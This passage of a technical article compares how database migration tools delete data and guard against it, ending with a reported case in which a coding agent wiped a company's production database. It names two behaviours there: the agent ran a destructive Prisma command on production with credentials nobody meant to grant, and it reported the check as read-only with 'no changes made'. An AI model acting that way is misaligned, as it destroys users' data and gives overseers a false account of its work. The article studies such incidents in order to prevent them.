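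Drizzle Kit's `--force` option only accepts data loss once the tool has worked out which changes to run. It doesn't settle whether a new table is a renamed version of an old one. In June 2026, the developer TheodoreSpeaks reported in *ci(migrations): fail dev schema push with an actionable error on rename/drop prompt* that an automated job had run `push --force` on a shared development database. The new schema added one table and removed two others, so Drizzle Kit tried to ask whether the new table was a rename. The job had no terminal for the prompt, and the command crashed.

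The team's staging and production databases didn't have this problem, because they ran a migration file that listed which tables to create and drop. TheodoreSpeaks proposed keeping the failure but adding a clearer error message, so that a person would fix the development database.

The crash protected the old tables only by accident. If the new schema had removed the two tables without adding one, Drizzle would not have asked about a rename, and `--force` would have accepted the deletion. It would also delete the shop's `phone` column whenever the code has no new column that could be a rename of it. Madden names `drizzle-kit push --force` alongside Prisma's push command as a way to delete any data that no longer matches the schema. He works for a competitor, but the Drizzle code supports his claim.

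Version 1.0 lets scripts answer both questions. Its JSON mode never prompts, so the user reruns the command with each decision about a rename or data loss in the `--hints` option. This is more precise than `--force` because someone has to specify what should happen to each item.

Other tools deal with renames in different ways:

- In Rails, the developer writes the migration and states the rename explicitly, so the tool has nothing to guess.
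- Django's `makemigrations` prompts the user when a removed field and a new one look alike. The default answer is "no", and a non-interactive run also treats the change as a removal and an addition.
- Prisma doesn't ask. By default, its version 6 writes a migration that creates a new column and drops the old one, and developers who want to keep the values have to edit the file before applying it.

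With all three, the decision ends up in a migration file that a colleague can read before it reaches production, whereas `push` doesn't create a file. Drizzle users who work with migration files also have to answer the rename question, but they do so earlier, when they generate the file. In Answer Overflow's *Is there a --force option for generating migrations in CI?*, a team that generated migrations in an automated job asked for a default answer. One reply asked why they didn't generate the files during development and include them with the code for review. That way, someone who knew the answer would have been there to give it.

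### Where Drizzle's own documentation calls for a reset

Drizzle's migration files don't reveal drift either. Drizzle Kit writes a new migration by comparing the code with a saved snapshot of the previous schema, so it misses any column that someone added to the database by hand.

The 0.x versions could also skip a migration without an error, because they applied only migrations created after the last one that had run. If a colleague wrote a migration on Monday and merged it on Friday, a database that had already run a migration from Wednesday would never get it. Version 1.0 looks for every migration the database hasn't run, whatever its date.

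Drizzle Kit also checks for conflicting migrations from different branches, such as when one renames a table that the other alters. The command `drizzle-kit generate --fix-conflicts` deletes the conflicting migrations and any that build on them, then writes a single replacement. For PostgreSQL projects, the upgrade notes warn: "Any database that ran a deleted migration must be reset."

This is the closest Drizzle comes to Prisma's old advice. On a developer's laptop, a reset makes sense after such a repair, because the history table lists files that no longer exist. But the advice covers "any database", and if the shop's production database had run one of those migrations, following it would delete every customer record. The safer reading is that nobody should use `--fix-conflicts` on a migration that has already reached production. Adding `--explain` lists the folders the command would delete,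 so the team can first compare them with production's history table.

Drizzle Kit has no reset command, so the user would have to drop the database by other means. Older versions had a `drizzle-kit drop` command, but it deleted migration files and didn't touch the database.

### Laravel, Flyway and TypeORM

Laravel's history table stores each migration's name and the batch in which it ran. Like Rails, Laravel doesn't compare this history with the live tables, and it relies on the database to raise an error if a migration conflicts with them.

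Laravel's most destructive command for this situation is `migrate:fresh`. It calls `db:wipe` to drop all tables and then runs the migrations, according to a developer's article on Zenn. The older `migrate:refresh` undoes the migrations one at a time before running them again. `migrate:fresh` arrived in version 5.5 and skips the undo steps, according to Laravel News' *Laravel Migrate Fresh Command*. That makes it useful when an undo step is broken or missing, which is likely in a project whose migration history has gone wrong.

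The two commands also differ in what they delete. If someone at the shop had created an `audit_log` table by hand, `migrate:refresh` would leave it alone because no migration mentions it, but `migrate:fresh` would drop it. The Packalyst listing for an add-on that offered its own `migrate:fresh` command warns that the command also drops tables that don't belong to the application. A shop that keeps its website and its accounting system in one database could lose the tables for both.

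By itself, Laravel's `db:wipe` leaves the database without tables. Merchant's *Drop tables, types and views using wipe artisan command in Laravel 6* lists options for also dropping views and PostgreSQL's custom types, and a force flag for running the command in production.

Flyway checks more than Rails, Django or Laravel do. Its `validate` command would catch any edit to 002, even an added comment, but not the `phone` column. The error message for an edited file lists two fixes, reverting the edit or running `repair`, which updates the history table and deletes no rows. This is the most helpful response to an edited migration among the tools described here.

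Flyway also used to have the most dangerous setting, `cleanOnValidationError`, which ran the `clean` command automatically whenever validation failed so that the next step could rebuild everything from the files. `clean` drops every object in the schemas Flyway manages, including tables, views and stored procedures. Suppose the shop had turned the setting on in a configuration that its production server also used. A developer adds a comment to migration 002 and deploys. The checksum no longer matches, so Flyway wipes the database without anyone typing a destructive command or answering a prompt, then runs the migrations. The deployment succeeds, but the `customer` table is empty.

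The option was off by default and meant for development. Flyway has since removed it, and from version 9 on, `clean` itself runs only if the project's configuration enables it.

TypeORM still has a setting, `synchronize: true`, that changes the database without a command. Each time the application starts, TypeORM compares the live database with the code and alters the tables to match, with no confirmation step. At the shop, restarting the website would be enough to drop `phone`. TypeORM's documentation warns against using the setting in production for this reason.

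Columns that are still in the code can lose data too. In 0.3 releases on PostgreSQL, TypeORM could respond to a new length limit on `email` by dropping and recreating the column, which deletes every email address. `synchronize` doesn't drop a table just because the code no longer mentions it, but a separate setting, `dropSchema`, deletes everything each time the application connects.

TypeORM announced that version 1.0 no longer loads settings automatically from environment variables that begin with `TYPEORM_`, so a stray variable on a server should no longer be able to switch on `synchronize`.

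### Which tools suggest a reset

Of these tools, only Prisma (up to version 7) names a reset command in its output when it finds drift. Drizzle's documentation calls for a reset, but only after a repair that has deleted migrations. Django's documentation explains how to start again from an empty database but doesn't present this as the fix for an inconsistent history. Rails suggests running the pending migrations, and Flyway suggests reverting the edit or repairing the history table. Laravel makes no suggestion. TypeORM's `synchronize` makes none either, because it has already changed the database by the time anyone checks.

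So a user of Rails, Django or Laravel who wipes a database to get past a migration error probably got the command from a guide, a forum or memory. The table shows what each command would do to the shop.

| Tool | What it compares | Response to a mismatch | What its destructive commands delete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisma, up to 7 | Live schema with replayed history; checksums | Reports drift and suggests `migrate reset` | `migrate reset`: all tables and rows. `db push`: the `phone` column |
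| Rails 8.1 | Version numbers only | Lists pending migrations and suggests `db:migrate` | `db:reset`, `db:migrate:reset`: the whole database. `db:schema:load`: every table listed in `schema.rb` |
| Django | Migration names and their order | Names the two migrations that are out of order; suggests nothing | `flush`: rows only. `migrate customers zero`: that app's tables and any that depend on them. `reset_db` (add-on): the whole database |
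| Drizzle | `push`: live schema with the code | Prompts about renames and data loss, then alters the database | `push`: the `phone` column; in 0.x, sometimes all rows of a table that gains a required column |
| Laravel | Migration names only | Passes on the database's error | `migrate:fresh`, `db:wipe`: all tables, including those of other applications |
| Flyway | Checksums of applied files | Suggests reverting the edit or running `repair` | `clean`: every object in the schemas it manages |
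| TypeORM | `synchronize`: live schema with the code | Alters the database at startup without asking | `synchronize`: the `phone` column. `dropSchema`: everything |

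## Why do these commands assume a disposable database?

The migration tools grew out of a workflow in which every database except production is a copy. A developer who breaks her copy deletes it and makes another, so running a command that deletes everything is routine.

### A database for every developer

One origin of this practice is Atlas, a project at the software consultancy Thoughtworks. When Pramod Sadalage joined it in 1999, the database design had more than 600 tables, but the first month's work needed only nine. He dropped the rest, after making a backup, as he recalled years later on a Thoughtworks podcast.

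Martin Fowler, a colleague of Sadalage, wrote up the team's methods in early 2003. In *Evolutionary Database Design*, he and Sadalage argue that developers learn by trying things out, so each needs a private database where a failed experiment affects nobody else. On Atlas, about thirty developers and their colleagues had around a hundred copies of the database on their workstations on any given day. Many database administrators thought so many copies would be unmanageable, but one full-time administrator looked after them with some part-time help. Scripts let the team copy, move and delete databases almost as easily as files.

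Each copy contained tables and sample rows, such as a list of US states and a few invented customers. When the team's master database changed, a script made the same change in every developer's copy and converted the existing rows. Other scripts compared a developer's copy with the master or exported the copy as a backup. The Atlas developers could therefore throw a copy away, but they didn't have to do so to sync with their colleagues again.

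Fowler says on the podcast that the article directly influenced David Heinemeier Hansson, the creator of Ruby on Rails, to put migrations into the framework. By 2008, some developers expected to be able to build a project's database from nothing. OdeToCode's *Three Rules for Database Work* (2008) describes the goal as walking up to any computer, fetching the latest code and running a simple tool to set up the database. Hunt, in *The unnecessary evil of the shared development database*, adds that a team with private copies has to write a script for its starting data, because most applications don't work with empty tables.

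### The database that tests erase

Automated tests need a database that is even more disposable. A test that expects three customers will fail if someone has added a fourth, so the rows have to be the same at the start of every run.

By default, a Rails application has three environments, called development, test and production, each with its own database. According to an older Ruby on Rails testing guide, tests can "mangle test data with confidence" because they don't touch the other two databases. Before the tests run, Rails empties each table that has a file of sample data, then loads the file. The code-hosting company GitHub rebuilt its whole test database before every run because, according to its *Today’s Outage*, the tests needed a known, clean starting point and different branches of the code could have different schemas.

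A development database is less predictable than a test database. O'Reilly's *Setting Up a Test Database with Fixtures* tells readers that its contents will and should change as they tinker. A seed script restores the rows written into it, but not the data people have entered since. Commands such as `prisma migrate reset` still treat a development database as disposable, the way GitHub treated its test database.

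### What a rebuild proves

Rebuilding a database can expose mistakes that an old copy hides. For example, the shop's developer ran migration 003, which adds `birthday`, and then switched to a branch without that file. If she now writes a page that displays birthdays, it will work on her laptop and fail on everyone else's. A reset removes the leftover column, so she sees the error straight away.

A rebuild also tests whether the migrations are complete. Suppose someone writes a migration that adds an index on the `phone` column:

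```sql
CREATE INDEX ON customer (phone);
```

This works in production, where the `phone` column exists. A new colleague who runs the migrations on an empty database gets an error, because no migration creates that column. The team might not discover the problem until a new colleague joins, unless it rebuilds a database from the migrations before then.

However, the migrations in a Prisma reset run on empty tables, so a reset misses mistakes that depend on existing rows:

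| New migration | Rebuild from nothing | Live table with 40,000 rows |
|---|---|---|
| Adds an index on `phone` | Fails, because the column doesn't exist | Works |
| Adds a required `birthday` column with no default | Works, because there are no rows to fill | Fails |

The Atlas method would catch the second mistake. Fowler and Sadalage point out that developers who change a database that already has sample rows must write migrations that can handle those rows. A team that always resets before testing a migration loses that check.

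### Five conditions

The case for a reset rests on five conditions:

1. The connection string leads to a private copy.
2. A script can regenerate every row that anyone cares about.
3. A person reads the warning before the data goes.
4. That person knows which database is connected.
5. No one else is using it.

These conditions don't all have to hold every time. If a developer's private copy contains only seed data and nobody else uses it, she can ignore the warning and lose nothing. The conditions about the person matter when the database isn't disposable. Even then, reading the warning isn't enough, because a developer may accept that all data will be lost if she believes she is connected to the database on her laptop.

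Some projects document these conditions, but more often developers have to know them already. The migration guide for MemberJunction, a software project, lists a dedicated development database as a prerequisite, prohibits running experimental migrations on a shared one, and calls for the `.env` file or its equivalent to point to the right place.

### One database for everything

In *HELP i think i just lost my database forever!*, a thread on the Rails forum, Kulik describes how an early user lost his data. He had been using Rails for about a month and wanted to look up how to roll back a migration. He typed `rake`, the name of the command-line tool, with nothing after it, which ran the tests by default. His development, test and production settings all pointed to the same database, so preparing for the tests erased his data.

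He had missed the warning, which was a comment in the configuration file. According to the comment, running `rake` would erase the test database, and users should never use that database for development or production. The warning was therefore meant to protect the development database as well as the production one.

Rails could rebuild Kulik's tables but could not restore the month of work he had put into them, and his nightly backups had left out this database. Another user advised him to extract the old SQL statements from the development log, and he used them to recreate his main table. A few hundred records in other tables no longer matched it because he had edited some of the main entries by hand.

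Someone replied to ask what had possessed him to use a single database. He had done so because he hadn't worked out how to keep separate ones in sync. He was a system administrator who handled the backups for 80 servers at work, so he was hardly careless about data in general, but he didn't know one convention of a framework that was new to him.

Beginners could easily have picked up the same habit from a tutorial. Linux Journal's *At the Forge*, a column that introduced readers to Rails, had them create three databases for a weblog and then worked only in the production one. The other two went unused until the column covered testing.

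### The right practice at the wrong address

GitHub had a separate test database, but while an engineer was upgrading the system that runs the tests automatically, a configuration error connected that system to the production database. Every test run began by destroying and recreating the database, so this one did the same to production. There was no warning, because a test suite that needed approval before every run would be useless.

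GitHub began restoring from its latest backup but postponed one very large table because it was slowing the work too much. Some changes made since the backup, such as updates to the state of pull requests (proposed code changes), may have been permanently lost. GitHub's engineers knew what their rebuild did, had good reasons for it, and had followed the practice correctly for months or years, but this didn't protect them from one wrong setting.

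Many projects keep that setting in an environment variable, a named value outside the code. A developer at the shop can therefore redirect every database command by editing one line in `.env`:

```text
# Monday
DATABASE_URL="...@localhost/shop"

# Tuesday, while looking into a customer's complaint
DATABASE_URL="...@db-live/shop"
```

A developer runs `prisma migrate reset` on Monday, and it deletes sample rows. If she then changes the database address to production and forgets to change it back on Tuesday, the same command deletes 40,000 customer records on Wednesday. She may even remember checking the address on Monday. Rails' developers evidently took this kind of mistake seriously, since BigBinary demonstrates a Rails 5 safety check with a development setting that points to a production database.

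Displaying the address in the prompt can help, but only if the user recognises it. In the complaint about `--create-only` copied by Lightrun, the prompt named a database called `emerald_jellyfish` on Amazon's hosted service. The user who answered "yes" didn't mention losing anything valuable, so the database may well have been disposable, but a stranger couldn't tell from the prompt whether it was a scratch copy or a company's only database. A name like `blog_production` indicates a production database, and `localhost` at least means that the database is probably on the user's own machine.

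Users can also get used to the confirmation prompt. Vincent's habit of typing "y" was safe on his local database but would be dangerous if his connection string changed.

### Shared databases and copied data

Private databases never became universal. Simple Talk's *To Not CI to Eye*, an undated editorial from a site run by Redgate, reports that around 80% of database development happens in shared environments, based on the company's own surveys. The editorial predates the current tools and gives no details of the surveys, so the number is only a rough guide to past practice. It explains that developers share because a large company's database may hold terabytes of data from complicated import processes, which is a lot to copy to every laptop. Redgate's *Kicking the Habit of Shared-Database Development* also mentions the shortage of disk space, as well as the trouble of keeping each copy's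 schema up to date.

In May 2026, Databricks wrote that a database for every developer "has stayed aspirational on most teams" because realistic copies take time and money. Databricks was promoting a product that makes such copies cheaply, so it had a reason to stress the difficulty, but Redgate's older articles give much the same account.

On a shared development database, a reset would delete the rows that every colleague was working with, in every table, though not the shop's real customer records. Hunt gives a milder example, in which one developer deletes all the user accounts to see how the application behaves without any, and so removes the accounts that the others use for testing.

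Shared databases are also less likely to have a complete seed script. OdeToCode notes that people like them partly because they serve as a central store of test data. When everyone can use the existing rows, nobody needs a script to recreate them. So a team that fails the condition about other users probably fails the one about regenerating rows too.

Surveys give some idea of what development databases contain. In Ozar's *Poll Results*, a 2019 poll of readers of a blog about Microsoft SQL Server, respondents could choose more than one answer:

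| Where developers work | Share |
|---|---|
| On the production database server | 9% |
| On a copy of production data, unchanged | 57% |
| On a copy with private details masked | 31% |
| On made-up data | 25% |

The 9% is the most worrying figure, but it may include some development databases on production servers, since one respondent complained that the poll had no option for those. Losing a copy of production is less of a concern because a team can usually make another, though that takes longer than running a seed script, and a reset won't do it for them.

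Some copies also collect rows that exist nowhere else. One respondent's copy predated most of the application's current features, and developers and testers had since filled it with their own test orders. Another wrote that their development databases couldn't be rolled back because of how they interacted with other servers.

Ozar's *What's In Your Development Database?* reports that when the poll was repeated in 2024, about half of respondents still let developers use unmasked production data. Redgate's *The State of the Database Landscape* (2024), a larger survey with 3,849 respondents, found that 47% used synthetic data for development and testing and 43% used a full production backup. Redgate sells tools for managing test data, and Ozar's respondents chose to take part, so neither survey is a fair sample of all developers. The surveys show that plenty of development databases hold more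 than seed data, but neither covered resets, so they don't show how often someone loses that data.

The local machine has also become a less reliable sign of a private database. In a survey from autumn 2024, Docker (2025) found that 64% of respondents developed mainly in non-local environments, up from 36% a year earlier. Docker had advertised the survey more widely than before, so some of the rise probably comes from a different mix of respondents. A remote environment can still be private, and 22% of respondents had a personal one, but the address of its database may look much like that of the live system.

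### When a reset is the right answer

Prisma tells users that these commands are for development, so by its own standard, resetting a production database is misuse. The reference page for `migrate reset` is labeled "For use in development environments only", and Prisma's *Limitations and known issues* states that `migrate dev` and `migrate reset` "should not affect production data".

This is a fair defence, but "development environment" could mean either the developer's laptop or the database it is connected to. According to the same reference page, Prisma takes the database address from the project's configuration file. On Wednesday, the shop's developer is working on unfinished code on her own laptop, so she could reasonably think she is following the rule.

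A reset has few drawbacks for a database that really is local and holds only seed data. Without one, a developer could spend an hour working out which leftover column came from which branch, and might still miss one. The commenter who let Prisma reset a development database to get a migration file had scripts to repopulate it, which is the situation these commands were made for.

Even a local database can stop being disposable, though. Suppose the shop's developer spends a week entering unusual orders by hand until she finds a combination that reproduces a customer's bug. The database is on her laptop and nobody else uses it, so Prisma's documentation permits a reset. The reset would delete the only rows that show the bug, unless she had first exported a copy, as the scripts on Atlas allowed developers to do.

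## How do the tools check which database they are about to wipe?

Three kinds of safeguard could stop a developer from resetting the production database when its address is still in her `.env` file.

An *environment check* reads the name of the environment the application is running in, such as "development" or "production". That name is set on the developer's laptop separately from the database address, so it can be "development" even when the application is connected to a production database.

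A *stored mark* is a label inside the database. Every machine that connects reads the same label, so a tool running on a laptop can detect that it is connected to production. But the label only records what someone last wrote there, and a copy of the database has the same label as the original.

A *confirmation prompt* leaves the decision to the user, who may know things no tool can check, such as whether a colleague still needs the rows. But a user who believes she is connected to her own database will probably answer "yes", and in a non-interactive run there is nobody to answer.

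Rails checks a mark stored in the database, and Laravel checks the environment. Django, Drizzle and Prisma (up to version 7) don't check the environment and at most ask the user to confirm.

### Rails stores the environment's name in the database

Rails 5 introduced a table called `ar_internal_metadata`, which holds the name of the environment that last ran migrations on the database. According to Rails' description of the change, the original reason was that people sometimes ran automated tests against production by accident, and the hosting company Heroku regularly received requests to restore databases afterwards.

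Before a destructive command, Rails connects to the database and reads the mark, as Rails' *lib/active_record/tasks/database_tasks.rb* shows for version 8.0.2. It compares the mark with a list of protected environments, which by default contains only "production". If the mark isn't on the list, Rails compares it with the current environment. Rails' *ActiveRecord::MigrationContext* adds the rules for a missing mark. Together they give these results for `db:drop`:

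| Mark in the database | Current environment | Result |
|---|---|---|
| production | development | Stops with `ProtectedEnvironmentError` |
| production | production | Stops with the same error |
| staging | development | Stops with `EnvironmentMismatchError` |
| development | development | Drops the database |
| None, but the history table lists migrations | Any | Stops with an error |
| None, and no Rails migration has run | Any | Drops the database |

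The last row matters if a developer pastes in the address of a database that Rails didn't build. A company's accounting database, for example, would have no mark and no Rails history, so Rails would let the developer drop it.

At the shop, the mark works as intended. BigBinary demonstrates almost the same case, in which Rails stops `db:schema:load` with the message "You are attempting to run a destructive action against your 'production' database".

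In *Alternative proposal to prevent destructive actions on production databases*, a thread on the Rails forum, a developer suggested that instead of using the mark, Rails could compare the current connection with the settings listed for production and ask for confirmation if they matched. Richard Schneeman, who had come up with the mark, replied that people copy their production settings into the development group when they need real data to debug something. Others use `DATABASE_URL` without listing the production address in the project's configuration, so there is nothing to compare. He wanted users to be "safe(r) even when you're not being careful".

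The mark also stops people from deleting harmless copies. makandra's *How to avoid ActiveRecord::EnvironmentMismatchError on "rails db:drop"* describes loading a copy of a staging database into development. The copy is still marked "staging", so Rails won't drop it. A copy of production data on a laptop would be marked "production" and cause the stricter error. Many teams develop on such copies, so their developers have an ordinary reason to learn how to bypass the check.

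Both error messages include ways to get past the check. The mismatch error gives the command `db:environment:set`, which changes the environment recorded in the database. The production error also explains how to continue, which according to BigBinary is to set the environment variable `DISABLE_DATABASE_ENVIRONMENT_CHECK`. If a developer adds that variable to her shell's startup file to deal with a copied database, she turns off the check for every database she connects to from that shell.

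### Which Rails commands skip the check?

In Code Climate's copy of the database commands, Rails runs the check before dropping a database, truncating its tables or loading the schema file. Both reset commands start with `db:drop`, so the check covers them. It doesn't cover `db:rollback`, which undoes migrations. If the shop's two migrations were ordinary Rails ones, `bin/rails db:rollback STEP=2` would undo 002 and then 001, and undoing 001 would drop the `customer` table. Rails would do this on the production database without reading the mark.

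Another gap in the code is that `db:drop` in development normally drops the test database too, but Rails reads the mark only in the databases configured for the current environment. If the shop's development settings point to a local database and its test settings mistakenly point to production, Rails would check the local database, find the mark "development" and then try to drop both. Running the same command in the test environment would avoid this, because Rails would then read the mark in production.

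The check also applies only to Rails' database commands. Ruby Toolbox's *rails_db_guard*, a listing for an add-on, says the mark does nothing when someone uses the application's console to delete rows. The add-on raises an error as soon as an application in another environment connects to a protected database. Its instructions show how to add "staging" to the protected list.

Rails has a check on the database's address, but only a few commands use it. `db:drop:all` drops only databases whose host is blank, `localhost` or `127.0.0.1`. It skips any others and prints a message that the task only modifies local databases. The ordinary `db:drop` doesn't check the address. An address check would stop the shop's developer from wiping the database at `db-live`. But it would also block resets of a private development database on a remote server, and it could miss a production database that an encrypted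 tunnel makes appear at `localhost`.

### Running migrations from a laptop changes the mark

The mark's main weakness is that Rails rewrites it when someone runs migrations. Except when Rails is undoing migrations, the *record_environment* method in version 7.2.3 replaces the stored name with that of the current environment, without checking the old one. Since `db:migrate` doesn't run the protection check, a laptop in development can relabel the production database.

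With the production address in her `.env` file, the shop's developer could remove the protection like this:

1. She runs `bin/rails db:schema:load`. Rails finds the mark "production" and stops.
2. She runs `bin/rails db:migrate`, the command that Rails recommends when migrations are pending. Rails changes the mark to "development".
3. She runs `bin/rails db:schema:load` again. The mark now matches her environment, so Rails replaces the `customer` table with an empty one.

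The second step doesn't have to change any tables. In a copy of the Rails source code from 2022 or earlier, `db:migrate` records the environment at the end of every run, even if no migrations were pending. A failed run may also be enough, because in Rails 7.2.3 `run_without_lock`, which runs a single chosen migration, records the environment before starting the migration, and that record would remain if the migration then failed.

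If the shop's deployment script runs `db:migrate`, the next deployment changes the mark back to "production". Until then, Rails treats the live database as a development database when a laptop set to the development environment connects to it. The production server would still refuse a reset, but the reason would be that its environment is "production" while the mark is "development".

This gap affects the situation Schneeman described, in which a developer has copied production settings to her laptop. The mark protects her only until someone runs migrations with those settings.

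### Laravel checks the name of the environment

Laravel reads the environment's name from the application's configuration, usually from a line in `.env`. Laravel's *ConfirmableTrait*, the code behind its warnings, asks for confirmation only if that name is "production". The shop's developer would have something like this on her laptop:

```text
APP_ENV=local
DB_HOST=db-live
DB_DATABASE=shop
```

If a developer runs `migrate:fresh` on her laptop while the application is connected to `db-live`, Laravel drops every table on `db-live` without a confirmation prompt, because the environment is set to `local`. That setting is correct, since the application is running on her laptop.

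The check is more useful when a person types a command on the production server. *Preventing Destructive Commands from Running in Laravel*, a post on the developer site DEV, describes how its author, then a junior developer, typed `php artisan migrate:fresh --seed` to refresh a local database and noticed, before pressing Enter, that the terminal was still connected to the production server. `APP_ENV` would normally be "production" on that server, so Laravel would have asked for confirmation.

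Since version 11.9, Laravel projects can also prohibit destructive commands. According to Laravel News' *Prevent Destructive Commands from Running in Laravel 11*, one line in the application's code covers `db:wipe`, `migrate:fresh`, `migrate:refresh` and `migrate:reset`:

```php
DB::prohibitDestructiveCommands($this->app->isProduction());
```

Bendig (2025) added the rollback command to the list in January 2025. A user soon questioned the change, agreeing that the other commands should never run in production but arguing that rollback was different.

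Prohibiting a command is stronger than asking for confirmation, because `--force` skips only the confirmation. However, the setting takes effect only in projects that add the line, and `isProduction()` reads the same environment name as the confirmation prompt. It returns false on the developer's laptop, so Laravel still drops the tables on `db-live`. The setting accepts any true-or-false value, so a project could base it on the database's address instead.

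### What the prompts in Django, Drizzle and Prisma show

Django has no built-in distinction between development and production databases. Its `flush` command prints a warning that includes the database's name but not its server, then waits for the user to type "yes". The shop's local and live databases are both called `shop`, so even if the developer read the warning carefully, she wouldn't be able to tell which one she was about to wipe.

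Django asks nothing before it undoes migrations, so `python manage.py migrate customers zero` runs straight away on whichever database the settings specify.

Drizzle Kit's prompt describes the data that would be lost but doesn't identify the database. The row count in the 0.x versions can help a developer recognize the wrong database only if her own is small. If she usually works on a full copy of production, 40,000 rows would look normal.

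Prisma's output gives the most direct clue, because it includes the database's name and server. `migrate reset` is meant only for development environments, but Prisma's reference page doesn't list any check that enforces this when a person runs the command at a terminal.

In Madden's account of one wipe, the `.env` file pointed to the production database, and the tool did not check for this.

### What happens when nobody can answer

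A program reads what the user types from its standard input stream. In a normal session, this stream comes from a terminal. In an automated job, it may come from a file or another program, or be empty. On Linux and macOS, a program can call the `isatty` function to check whether the stream is a terminal. Node.js, which runs Prisma and Drizzle Kit, offers the same test as `process.stdin.isTTY`. Some tools also check for the `CI` environment variable, which many automated build services set.

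This test can't confirm that a person is at the terminal. Software can open a *pseudo-terminal*, which behaves like a terminal window, and run the migration tool inside it. The prompt then appears as usual, and the software can type the answer.

Prisma stops when a command needs confirmation and the run is non-interactive. Madden quotes two of its messages. For a reset, Prisma prints:

```text
Use --force to run this command without user interaction.
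```

For a schema push that would lose data, it prints:

```text
Use the --accept-data-loss flag to ignore the data loss warnings
```

Each message explains how to rerun the command so that it succeeds, but neither suggests checking the connection string. This helps when the database is disposable, because an automated job that rebuilds a test database needs the flag. But the shop's developer would get the same advice for the database with 40,000 customers. Madden thinks such messages are part of why coding agents go through with these commands.

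In production, Laravel cancels a command that needs confirmation if nobody can answer the prompt. Its documentation describes this for commands started from a web panel, which print "APPLICATION IN PRODUCTION" and then "Command cancelled". Users who accept the risk can then add `--force`.

According to the documentation, this most often happens with `migrate`, the ordinary command for applying new migrations, so teams have good reason to run `php artisan migrate --force` in every deployment. The same page lists `migrate:fresh --force`, which deletes every table, among the related commands. Someone who has seen `--force` work safely in hundreds of deployments may not realise how much more it permits with `migrate:fresh`.

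Drizzle Kit's rename question crashed the automated job that TheodoreSpeaks reported. A question about data loss would probably end the same way without `--force`.

Django doesn't test for a terminal before `flush` asks its question. It simply reads a line from standard input, so the result depends on what the input contains:

```text
python manage.py flush < /dev/null    # no input: crashes
echo yes | python manage.py flush     # deletes all rows
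python manage.py flush --no-input     # deletes all rows
```

With `--no-input`, Django treats the answer as "yes". In `makemigrations`, the same option answers "no" to the rename question. The flag only suppresses the prompt, and each command has its own default answer.

Rails doesn't prompt before a reset, so it behaves the same with or without a terminal. If the mark passes the check, the reset runs immediately.

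### Which tools would stop at the shop

Suppose the developer's environment is "development" (or "local" in Laravel), her `.env` file contains the production address, and she uses no force flags. For Rails, suppose also that the mark is still "production".

| Command | With the developer at a terminal | In a non-interactive run | What would let it through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rails: `db:reset`, `db:schema:load` | Stops because of the mark | Stops because of the mark | `DISABLE_DATABASE_ENVIRONMENT_CHECK`, or running `db:migrate` from the laptop first |
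| Laravel: `migrate:fresh` | Runs without asking | Runs | Nothing needed |
| Django: `flush` | Asks, naming the database `shop` | Crashes if there is no input | "yes" on standard input, or `--no-input` |
| Django: `migrate customers zero` | Runs without asking | Runs | Nothing needed |
| Drizzle: `push` | Asks, listing the loss of `phone` | Probably crashes | `--force` |
| Prisma: `migrate reset` | Asks, naming the database and server | Stops and names `--force` | `--force` |
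| Prisma: `db push` | Asks about the loss of `phone` | Stops and names `--accept-data-loss` | `--accept-data-loss` |

Only Rails stops because the database is the production one. Django, Drizzle and Prisma require confirmation for any database, even one on a laptop that holds only test data. A refusal from one of them is therefore no evidence that the database is valuable, and developers who use these tools in scripts will often be right to add the flag that skips confirmation. But if the shop's team puts `prisma migrate reset --force` in the script that rebuilds its local databases, the same script will wipe the production database on Wednesday, when `.env` contains the production address.

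## What happened when coding agents ran these commands?

Wisp's *How to Forensically Investigate a Database Wipe*, published on 10 July 2026, is one of the most detailed accounts of such a wipe. Wisp sells blog management software, and its team was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The first sign of trouble was that a user logged back in and got a new account. Staff searched the application logs for a mass deletion, then checked recent deployments and scheduled jobs, and found nothing.

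### What was left in Wisp's database

When they counted the rows in the `User` table, they found only three, all created after the loss. People had logged in again, and the application had created accounts for them.

A table can end up empty because someone deleted its rows, or because someone dropped the table and created it again. Wisp told the two apart using the records that PostgreSQL keeps about its own tables:

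| What Wisp checked | What it found | What a mass `DELETE` would have left |
|---|---|---|
| Prisma's history table, `_prisma_migrations` | Missing | The table, untouched |
| PostgreSQL's estimate of the rows in each table | -1, the value for a new table | An estimate based on the old rows |
| PostgreSQL's count of deleted rows | Near zero | A large number |

A separate namespace that belonged to an internal tool, and that Prisma didn't manage, still held months of data. Wisp concludes that only a Prisma command could have wiped exactly the data that was lost. That's a little too strong, since somebody's own script could have dropped and rebuilt the same tables, but the evidence was a good reason to look at Prisma first.

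The automated deployments couldn't have caused it, because they ran only `migrate deploy` and `migrate status`, and a successful deployment would have left rows in the history table. So Wisp started looking for a command that a person or coding agent had run from a developer's machine.

### "Read-only checks only"

Claude Code saves a transcript of each session on the user's computer. Wisp searched nearly 2,000 of these files for destructive Prisma commands and found one match, last modified around the time of the loss. According to that transcript, the agent had run this command at 14:32:39 UTC:

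```bash
npx prisma migrate diff --from-migrations prisma/migrations \
  --to-url "$PROD" --shadow-database-url "$PROD"
```

`$PROD` stands for the address of the production database. The command compared the migration files with production, but it also set production as the shadow database, which Prisma wipes before it replays the files.

Seconds before running the command, the agent wrote "Read-only checks only: no edits, no writes." Right afterwards, it wrote "Prod is completely healthy. No changes made: all read-only."

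The oldest new row in the `User` table dates from 14:33:51, 72 seconds after the command. Wisp treats this match as making a likely explanation certain. But the timing alone shows only that the wipe happened before 14:33:51, because the rows that could have shown how long before were gone. The command is better evidence because it would produce the damage Wisp had already found: tables rebuilt and empty, no history table, and nothing touched outside Prisma's namespaces.

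The all-clear may have come from the comparison itself, since Prisma would find no drift in a database it had just rebuilt from the same files. Wisp doesn't quote the command's output, so this is a guess, but it would explain how a database with no customer records could appear to have no problems.

The agent also knew which database it was using, but it misunderstood what the command does. The address was in a variable called `PROD`, and the agent's own notes refer to "Prod". The shop's developer, by contrast, thinks she is connected to her laptop. A prompt that displayed the server's name would have helped her but would have given the agent no new information.

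The search that Wisp printed covers `db push`, `migrate reset`, `migrate dev` and the force flags, but not `migrate diff`, the command that did the damage. Presumably it found the session because one of the other terms appeared there too. Anyone reusing the search would need to add `migrate diff` to catch that command reliably.

### Who gave Wisp's agent the password?

In this version, the agent was working in a Git worktree, an additional working folder for the same project, and picked up the production address and owner-level credentials from a `.env` file there. Someone had put the credentials in the file during an earlier debugging session and never removed them, so the agent had access to production without anyone deciding to grant it.

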